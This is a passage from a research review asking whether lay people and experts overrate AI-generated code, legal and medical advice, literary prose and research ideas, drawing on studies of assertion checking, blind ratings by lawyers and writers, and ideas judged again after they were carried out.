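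The same two models scored higher on a second benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026). Practising engineers wrote its 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, again with blockers for anything a maintainer would refuse to merge. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks are still difficult. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

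A strict reviewer would thus still find many problems in current models' code, at least on the difficult tasks chosen for FrontierCode and ExpertCrowd-SWE. Both benchmarks combine whether code works and whether it is good in one score, so they can't show how many changes work but fall short on quality, or whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed. Measuring the gap today would require running ordinary tests on a set of changes by current models and having maintainers review the same changes.

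### Can programmers tell when a short check is wrong?

Since nobody can read all the code that AI produces, some researchers propose that people review something shorter, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a required condition and raises an error if it doesn't. An AI system would write the program and a few assertions, and the developer would review only the assertions. This saves effort only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

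*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw about ten short functions, one at a time, each with an AI-written assertion about what the function returns. The programmers could assume the function was right. They decided whether the assertion described it correctly and rated their confidence.

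Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they judged wrongly. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one.

The most lopsided results were for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns one 1, but the assertion requires two and reports an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

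Whether these programmers overrated the assertions depends on how many of the assertions were right. They wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones and wrongly accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. If p is the share of correct assertions, the surplus of false acceptances over false rejections is

overrating = 0.51 × (1 − p) − 0.26 × p

About half of the assertions in the experiment were correct, and the programmers overrated them by 12.5 percentage points. If 66% had been correct, the two kinds of error would have cancelled out. If 90% had been correct, which is plausible for a good modern model, the same error rates would have made the programmers underrate the assertions by 18 points, though they might have become more trusting if they rarely met a mistake. So people can be bad at noticing faults and still underrate the work on average. For an overseer, the 51% of wrong assertions that the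 programmers accepted matters more than the average, because a wrong assertion that is accepted can hide a fault in the program.

Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to some assertions and preregistered the prediction that these explanations would help. Overall, the comments did not make the programmers more accurate, even when they were exactly right. Programmers did worst with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions. Their accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, yet their confidence was higher with the incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). That difference in accuracy may be chance, but programmers did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. An agent's summary of its own work often leaves out conditions in the same way.

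Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools predicted how accurate participants were. But all the participants could read Python, and most had one to ten years of experience, so the result doesn't cover complete beginners. With 86 people, the study could also have missed a modest advantage for the experts.

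In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each, and they made 11 mistakes in 50 judgments. Seven of the mistakes came from the 12 judgments in which the programmer relied partly on intuition, for instance saying that the assertion sounded right. The programmers did better when they could match each condition in the assertion to the description of the function.

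The experiment has no human-written assertions, so it can't show that people accept wrong assertions more easily from AI than from a colleague. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### Do beginners think more highly of AI code?

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers, found no sign that less experienced people rate AI code more highly. All of them practised "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and judging the result mainly by running it. They rated their agreement with statements about the code's quality on a five-point scale. In every group, the median answer to every statement was between 3 and 4, and experience accounted for less than 1% of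 the variation. All three groups tended to agree that AI code can be clean and well structured, and also that it is fast to produce but flawed.

These ratings don't show that beginners judge AI code as soberly as professionals do, because they are opinions about AI code in general, and each person was thinking of different code. Among the professionals, 69% used vibe coding at work. Among the non-developers, 28% did, and most used it for hobbies. Suppose a hobbyist with a recipe website and a professional who maintains a payment system both give AI code a 4 for quality. If the website leaks its users' passwords, the hobbyist has overrated the code, while the professional may be exactly right. Finding that error would require a reference for each piece of code, because the two ratings are the same. People may also mean different things by "clean", and Fawzy and colleagues point out that professionals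 and non-developers may both have heard the same talk about the limits of AI.

The groups were not clearly distinct. Fawzy and colleagues asked 96 of the participants about their experience twice, four weeks apart, and 25 of them placed themselves in a different group the second time, mostly moving to the novice group. Mixing up the groups makes real differences between them harder to find, and the survey was large enough to detect only differences of at least medium size.

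The groups differed more in what they did with the code than in what they thought of it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code. People who regularly wrote code without AI checked more often, and once the analysis accounted for such habits, group membership no longer mattered. Fawzy and colleagues relied on people's own descriptions of their habits and did not watch anyone work.

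Ratings of identical code would be better evidence, but they are scarce. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that few studies of AI-written code involve human reviewers. In one of its examples, a single master's student did the rating.

In the closest comparison, from *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), ten people rated AI explanations of what was wrong with 30 faulty programs. The five with one year of programming experience gave higher ratings than the five with three years. This is what we would expect if expertise makes people more critical. But the groups are tiny, and all ten people count as novices in the study. The explanations may also have been more useful to the people who knew less, in which case neither group overrated them.

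In a larger experiment, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers solved a JavaScript problem on their own, then saw a solution labelled as AI-generated, which they could use to improve their answer. Adoption was measured by how closely their final code resembled the AI's. More experienced programmers did not adopt significantly less of the AI code. Programmers at all levels tended to adopt more of it when it contained explanatory comments. All the AI solutions were correct, so adopting them was no mistake, and the experiment can't show whether experts would have been warier of bad code. Comments are partly a surface feature, but they can also help a reader understand the code, so their effect isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility.

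Studies that looked only at beginners do find that they overrate AI code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that students in a first programming course often misunderstood AI code, partly because they assumed it was more correct than it was, and partly because they had limited skill and the code's style was unfamiliar.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals, none of whom programmed for a living, to read an AI system's description of eight data analyses and list any shortcomings. The participants never saw the code. To make them suspicious, Virk and Liu warned them in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and paid the three best performers a bonus.

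The professionals still missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. When asked how sales would respond to prices between $800 and $1,200, the AI tried only $1,000, and half of the ten professionals noticed. Most didn't object when an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored the holidays, though marketing people tend to know how holidays affect sales. They were better at spotting errors in the description than omissions from it.

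The professionals also raised some mistaken objections. One wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it, which is normally a bad idea. So distance from the details produced errors in both directions, though the study doesn't measure whether the professionals' overall opinion was too high.

Better presentation helped a little. In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into clear steps, and eight of the nine who saw this version of the pricing task noticed the flaw. When the description also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it. One marketing manager found the alternatives too technical and said many decision-makers "would like to just see summary points with recommendations", which would take them even further from the details.

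Virk and Liu did not have data scientists review the same descriptions, so nobody knows how much better experts would have done. An expert who saw only the description could not have found a fault that existed only in the code.

### Misplaced confidence in security

Worries that people trust AI code too much have centred on security, where a fault can stay hidden for years because the program works normally until someone attacks it. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which users tended to rate AI code as more secure than it was. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a finding by Ji and colleagues that developers rate AI code as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

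The second claim is stronger because it also needs evidence about human code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI. These figures can show that someone is wrong to assume AI code is safe, but not that human code would be safer, since it has plenty of security holes too.

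Experience does, in a sense, protect against this kind of overconfidence, but years on the job may be the wrong way to measure it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed engineers and watched them code with AI assistants. One participant with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in a program's permission checks that more senior participants missed. Another participant, who had more experience, found further weaknesses by systematically questioning the AI about the finished code.

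The study attributes both successes to knowledge of security and a habit of checking. It is small and based on individual cases, but it fits the assertion experiment, where general programming experience did not predict who would spot a mistake. A company that relies on its most senior engineer for final review may therefore get less protection than it expects if that engineer has never had to think about how an attacker would use the code.

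## Do lay readers rate AI legal advice and prose higher than experts do?

Lay people and professionals both read legal advice, medical advice and fiction, so these fields are good for testing whether expertise makes people more critical of AI work. When general readers and trained writers judged the same short pieces of literary prose, the general readers rated the AI's work higher than the trained writers did. The main legal studies, however, each included only lay people or only experts, and in one of them the experts preferred AI answers.

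### Lay people rating legal advice

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) tested how willing lay people are to act on AI legal advice in *Objection Overruled!*. They wrote 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a British online forum. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered all of them, and three UK lawyers answered the ones in their own fields. In the first experiment, 100 UK adults each read nine answers by the AI and nine by the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one. Only half of them knew who had written each answer. A second experiment, with 78 new people, repeated the version in which participants weren't told who had written the answers.

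| Experiment | AI advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| First, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Second, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The effect size here is

d = average of (AI rating − lawyer rating) ÷ standard deviation of those differences across people

If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.55 means that about 71% of people gave the AI's advice a higher average rating than the lawyers', and an effect size of 0.37 means that about 64% did. The preference appeared again in a second sample, but it was small, at most half a point on a nine-point scale.

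With the source shown, the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers' average was 0.56 points higher among people who knew the sources than among those who didn't, and the AI's was 0.19 points higher. So the gap narrowed mainly because people thought better of the lawyers' work, and there is no sign that they thought worse of the AI's. The evidence that showing the source changed the gap at all is weak, since the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if it did as if it didn't.

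Some participants may have guessed the source anyway. In a third experiment, Schneiders and colleagues asked 110 people to judge whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have correctly picked the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The AI's advice was harder to read than the lawyers', so ease of reading doesn't explain why people favored it. It averaged 72 on Lix, a readability scale on which higher scores mean harder text, while the lawyers' advice averaged 57. The AI's answers were also shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. Schneiders and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. The AI's advice may also have felt safer to act on, because lawyers tend to hedge and language models' answers tend to sound confident.

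These experiments show a preference, but we can't tell whether it was a mistake, because nobody checked whether the advice was correct. In one problem, a council has rejected someone's plan for a coloured metal fence and told them to put up a plain timber one. The AI recommended complying. The lawyer answered that a fence that meets the height requirements needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed the AI's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. But the lawyers may have made mistakes in other answers, possibly on points the AI got right.

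### The effect of the AI label

If lawyers had rated the same advice and scored the AI's lower, we would still need to know whether they had been told who wrote it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, measured how much that knowledge matters. They asked 75 Czech lawyers and law students to rate two acknowledgements of debt, one-page documents in which a debtor confirms owing money. People had written both documents, one brief and the other more detailed. Each participant saw one labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-written, and the researchers swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

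Each document carried each label about equally often, so the difference between the labels' average scores doesn't reflect the quality of the documents. On a five-point scale, correctness averaged 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label, and language quality averaged 4.55 and 3.97. The label affected correctness scores about as much as the choice of document did, since the detailed document scored 0.43 points higher than the brief one.

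Law students seemed to react to the label more strongly than practising lawyers did. The students' correctness scores differed by 0.62 points between the labels, compared with 0.31 for the lawyers. We would expect this if experience helps people judge the text itself, but with so few participants the difference may be due to chance.

The written comments suggest that the label mostly affected matters of judgment. Both documents met the legal requirements, and nobody complained that they didn't. The complaints were about matters such as structure, missing detail and unprofessional wording, where a reader who expects faults can usually find some. Yet 93% of the same participants thought that AI could fully automate documents like these.

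Harasta and colleagues did not include unlabelled documents, so their results could mean that people penalise AI, that they give humans a bonus, or both. The lay participants in *Objection Overruled!* seem to have given humans a bonus. Research in medicine points more towards a penalty for AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes how people rate AI advice highly when they don't know its source but have reservations once they do. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study in which people found medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, even under a physician's supervision.

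An executive or client who knows that AI did the work might therefore underrate it for that reason alone. This knowledge can also create a false gap between expert and lay ratings. If a lawyer knows that AI wrote a text and a lay reader doesn't, the lawyer may score it lower because of its source rather than because of a fault the lay reader missed.

### Law professors who did not know the source

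*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what experts think of AI legal writing. Sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same casebook at fourteen US law schools submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about a case or a rule, some were about the reasons behind a rule, and others were about an invented situation, such as one in which someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and shouts "I revoke" when the swimmers are halfway.

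Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two AI systems answered all 40 questions. These were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers. They could also flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning.

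The judges made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. In comparisons between an AI and a professor, the AI's answer won 75% of the time. All sixteen judges preferred the AI's answers overall, the least enthusiastic in 56% of cases. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with AI, and the worst won 3%. On average, the judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

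The AI did nearly as well on invented situations (Gemini won 74% of comparisons) as on questions about known cases (77%), so it wasn't winning only by remembering the textbook. Salinas and colleagues also found that professors whose own answers had done well were about as likely to choose the AI as the other professors were.

They also tested whether style explained the AI's wins. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability, confident wording and references to legal authority, and built a statistical model that predicted the winner of each comparison from these features alone. Professors tended to choose longer answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen. But more readable answers won slightly less often, and confident wording made no clear difference. The AI won more often than the model predicted,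 and the gap was largest where its style gave it the least advantage.

The test makes it unlikely that the professors were simply rewarding length or a confident tone. It is weaker evidence against subtler effects of style, because the model relied on counts of words and phrases, which can miss what makes a well-written explanation impressive. Length is also hard to classify as style or substance, since a longer answer may include an exception that the shorter one leaves out.

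The professors did not spend long reading, either. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds, roughly enough time to read two 90-word answers once. One reading is probably enough for a contracts professor to catch a wrong rule, but perhaps not a subtle misstatement of an unfamiliar case.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than their common preference for AI required. The excess is modest for some kinds of question. Two professors who each chose Gemini 76% of the time, independently of each other, would agree in a little over 63% of cases:

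0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.635

Actual agreement averaged about 65% on the invented situations and on questions about legal doctrine, which is barely higher. Agreement on policy questions was 77%, which is better evidence of a common standard.

The sixteen volunteers came from a pool of 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook, and professors at top-ranked schools were overrepresented among them. The study is still hard to dismiss as evidence about AI explanations of contract law, because the judges were specialists, did not know the source of the answers, and had human answers to compare them with. If lay people also prefer AI legal answers, they may be right, at least for questions like these.

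### From short answers to briefs and contracts

The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. The AI systems had instructions to be equally brief, but a model can produce a polished paragraph in seconds, which a hurried professor can't. The result shows that AI beats an expert's quick reply, but not that it beats the same expert with an afternoon to do research. In *Objection Overruled!*, by contrast, the lawyers often took days or weeks to return a single paragraph.

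A legal brief can also contain hidden defects that a short teaching answer has little room for. Its factual claims rest on documents that the person rating it may not have read, and it cites cases that may not exist. Schneiders and colleagues recall *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which a lawyer relied on cases that an AI had made up. An expert who reads such a brief for style and reasoning could easily prefer it to an honest one, because a made-up case can fit the argument perfectly. Finding the problem depends less on expertise than on checking closely enough to look the case up.

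Contracts are harder still to judge by reading. Suppose clause 9 of an AI-drafted lease lets the tenant leave early, but clause 31 makes the tenant liable for the full term's rent. Each clause may be well written, and an expert who compares each one separately with a colleague's version might prefer the AI's both times. The conflict matters only when the tenant leaves early, perhaps years later. None of the 40 questions required anyone to keep thirty clauses consistent or to find out what a client wanted.

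Earlier evaluations of legal AI were often less favourable, and many concluded that leading models were not yet acceptable for legal analysis or for advising students. Salinas and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method, since many of those evaluations scored answers against a fixed standard and some had no human answers for comparison. The earlier studies also used models without the extended reasoning of newer ones. Both explanations are plausible. An answer that loses marks against a fixed standard because it contains an error can still be better than what a busy professor would have said.

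Newer models probably do better than the two in the study. Salinas and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, judge answers from nine more systems, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and put every AI system above the average professor. No professor read those answers, so the ranking only predicts what professors would prefer.

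### Lay trust in medical answers of known accuracy

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people accept inaccurate medical answers from AI. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 lay people then rated a selection of answers without knowing the source.

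The lay readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively. Only the high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors'. The readers also said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

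One exchange shows how this could happen. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know what causes the condition would find nothing wrong with the AI's answer. Some of the doctors' answers also have spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and lay readers rated the AI's answers easier to understand.

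This is better evidence of overrating than the legal experiments provide, but the four physicians whose ratings served as the reference knew they were rating AI answers. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI's significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. A label effect like the one among Czech lawyers may have put some decent AI answers in the low-accuracy group.

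The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is less exposed to this problem. All of those answers carried the same label for the physicians, so a general dislike of AI would have lowered all the scores without much changing which answers scored worst. Lay readers accepted the two groups at rates only 8 percentage points apart, so they seem to have missed most of what the physicians saw. The evidence that lay readers overrate AI in particular is much weaker, because Shekar and colleagues did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy for the lay readers, who may have been just as ready to accept a bad answer from a doctor.

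GPT-3 is long obsolete, and wrong answers are rarer now. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. Clinicians who checked the AI answers generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors. Lay readers still have trouble recognizing the errors that remain. In *But it sounded confident*, participants mostly agreed with accurate medical advice from a chatbot, but their reactions to inaccurate advice varied widely, and they showed notable agreement with some of it.

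### Trained writers and general readers

The clearest comparison of experts and lay people comes from literary prose, because both groups judged the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) from a leading US programme. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. They had no time limit and earned $75 a passage, so the human work was much stronger than in the law study.

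GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages on the same content, without knowing which was which. From each pair, they chose the better-written passage and, separately, the one closer to the original author's style. The writers never judged their own passages.

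In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and repeated the comparisons.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the AI passage in a share p of the pairs, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one:

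odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, so general readers' ratio of 1.82 for quality means they chose the AI passage in about 57% of pairs, and the writers' 0.13 means they chose it in about 27%.

| AI version and question | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose AI | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
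| Prompted, quality | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
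| Fine-tuned, style | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

With ordinary prompting, general readers preferred the AI's passages while writers preferred the human ones, and the shares choosing the AI differed by 30 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the writers also preferred the AI's passages, narrowly for quality and by a wide margin for style. General readers favored the fine-tuned passages even more, which left a 12-point gap between the groups on quality.

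The writers were therefore first reacting to the models' default style, not expressing a fixed objection to machine prose. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly a prompted passage scored as AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it, partly because of its clichés. General readers showed no such dislike.

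Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the experiment further, with 131 lay judges and a majority vote on each pair. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs where the AI was prompted, and the AI text in 62.2% of pairs where it was fine-tuned. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% in the individual judgments because a majority vote amplifies a shared preference. If three judges each prefer the human text 73% of the time and vote independently, the majority will prefer it about 82% of the time.

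### How far each group agreed

The last column of the table shows how far readers within a group agreed with each other. The measure, Cohen's kappa or a close relative, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that readers always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. If both choices are equally common, a κ of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage 54% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A κ of 0.41 would mean about 70%.

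So the writers shared a standard to a fair degree, and general readers barely did. The average of hundreds of general readers still indicates what the public likes, but one general reader's choice barely helps predict the next reader's, so an organisation that lets a single non-specialist approve AI prose mostly learns what that person likes.

The writers' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because it could reflect shared taste rather than real differences in quality. They had trained in similar programmes, where they presumably learned to dislike similar things, and they were comparing AI text with the work of people like themselves.

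### Different tastes or mistakes?

The reasons readers gave in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study suggest that lay judges and experts wanted different things. Lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the use of images, and quoted the passages more often. One lay judge complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences. That complaint is a matter of taste if the judge was rating quality, but it would have been a mistake if the judge was rating how closely the passage resembled Wallace.

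Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno argue in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) that much of the disagreement in earlier studies comes from such differences in taste. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most.

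When they sorted the readers into two groups by these features alone, the groups largely matched the readers' expertise. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered more for the mostly lay group, while rhythm, changes in emotional tone and the range of themes mattered more for the mostly expert group. Literature students fell into both groups.

The theory behind the method is that a reader adds up a story's features, each multiplied by how much the reader cares about it. Take a made-up case with two features, scored out of 10. An AI story gets 8 for clarity and 4 for originality, and a human story gets 5 and 8. A general reader gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and originality 0.3, and a trained writer does the reverse:

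general reader: AI = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, human = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

trained writer: AI = 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, human = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1

The two readers disagree about which story is better, and neither is mistaken. Suppose a third reader cares about originality as much as the writer does but has never seen the AI's stock phrases before. This reader thinks the AI's story is highly original, scores it 8 for originality, and gives it a total of 8.0. That rating is wrong by the reader's own standards, and the reader would probably retract it after seeing the same phrases in ten other AI stories.

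Marco and colleagues can't distinguish readers who don't notice clichés from readers who don't mind them, because a computer measured the stories' features and their method has no record of how original each story seemed to its reader. The lay and expert readers also judged mostly different stories, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. One lay group compared a small AI model with average human writers, while some of the experts compared AI with stories from *The New Yorker*.

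There is some direct evidence that a reader erred by their own standards, but that reader was an expert. After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them AI-written passages they had preferred without knowing the source. One writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more distinctive one. But the writer said this after learning that AI had written the passage, which may partly explain the reaction.

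Judgments of style come closer to having a right answer, because readers could compare both passages with the original author's writing. With the prompted models, general readers split almost evenly on which passage was the better imitation, while the writers chose the human one 71% of the time and agreed with each other fairly well. The general readers most likely missed real differences, which makes them less accurate, but their near-even split shows little bias towards AI.

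Whose judgment of writing quality to use depends on what the text is for. A publisher who wants to know what general readers will enjoy should ask general readers, and the trained writers' lower opinion is no reason to think that those readers overrate the AI's work. Readers' preferences are much less useful for judging legal advice, such as whether a tenant can be evicted.

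## Does AI research still look good once it is carried out or checked in detail?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert reviewers' scores for human and AI research ideas before and after other researchers had carried the ideas out. Scores for the AI ideas fell far more than scores for the human ones. The study varied how much reviewers could see but used experts both times. This makes its results easier to interpret than a gap between lay and expert ratings, because lay readers and experts differ in what they know and often in what they like.

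### Carrying out the ideas

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same three researchers. In that study, 49 specialists in natural language processing, which deals with how computers handle human language, wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics, such as reducing social bias. A panel of 79 reviewers scored the written proposals without knowing which were the AI's, and rated the AI ideas as more novel. The reviewers also scored effectiveness, but they had to predict it because nobody had tried any of the methods yet.

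For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named topics they were willing to work on and received a randomly chosen idea from those topics, without learning its source. The choice was random because researchers might otherwise have taken the best ideas. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. The 43 who finished spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote up the results in a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers read the papers and the code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

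| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Extra drop for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 1.35 |

On the second panel's effectiveness scale, a 6 means a method clearly beats existing ones in some tests, and a 3 means it mostly does no better. The AI ideas fell from a 6 to a little above a 3.

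Reviewers may simply be harder on finished papers than on plans. The overall scores suggest that they were, since the human ideas lost 0.63 points there. With the scores after execution as the reference, subtracting the human ideas' drop removes this general strictness and leaves the part that is specific to AI ideas. For effectiveness,

excess for AI = (6.003 − 4.125) − (4.833 − 4.782) = 1.878 − 0.051 = 1.827

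The human ideas' effectiveness score fell very little compared with that of the AI ideas, and the human ideas' overall score fell about a third as much. The AI ideas' scores fell more on all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant each time.

The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead over the human ones, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse. The AI ideas had lower average scores on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each of the 43 ideas counts once. If every review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of a project all depend on whether the same experiment worked, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence.

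Scores also varied a lot between individual ideas. Si and colleagues published eight randomly selected projects in full. The five based on AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0 overall, and the three based on human ideas scored between 3.0 and 5.3.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

The first panel often gave the proposals the benefit of the doubt. One reviewer thought an AI idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but admitted that the method might not work at all. Once the ideas had been carried out, almost all reviewers discussed the results, which often heavily affected their scores. One AI idea for making a model's replies more empathetic was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

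No reviewer could have known that from the proposal. But the second panel also criticised flaws that a reader could have spotted in the proposals. One project measured success differently from other work on the same problem, which made comparison difficult. Another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, although well-known benchmarks existed. The reviewers who read the proposals had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high computing costs.

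The people carrying out the ideas found further problems. One person removed a nonexistent dataset from an AI plan. Another AI plan relied on two real datasets, but they lacked the information about speakers' social backgrounds that its experiments needed. Human plans had flaws too. For example, one proposed an outdated type of language model.

A reviewer could have found the missing dataset with a quick search, but finding out that a method doesn't work takes weeks of experiments. The study can't show how much of the drop came from each kind of problem, because the second panel received more detail and the results at the same time. Separating the two would require a third panel that checked the plans closely without seeing any results. If most of the drop came from the results, an overseer who read an AI system's research plans more carefully would still overrate them.

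### Other explanations for the larger drop

The AI ideas' larger fall in scores is probably not due to regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that are high partly through luck to be lower the next time. They did start higher, but Si and colleagues did not pick ideas for their high scores, and lucky and unlucky ratings should largely cancel out across 24 AI ideas. The AI ideas' initial lead of 1.17 points in effectiveness was also very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

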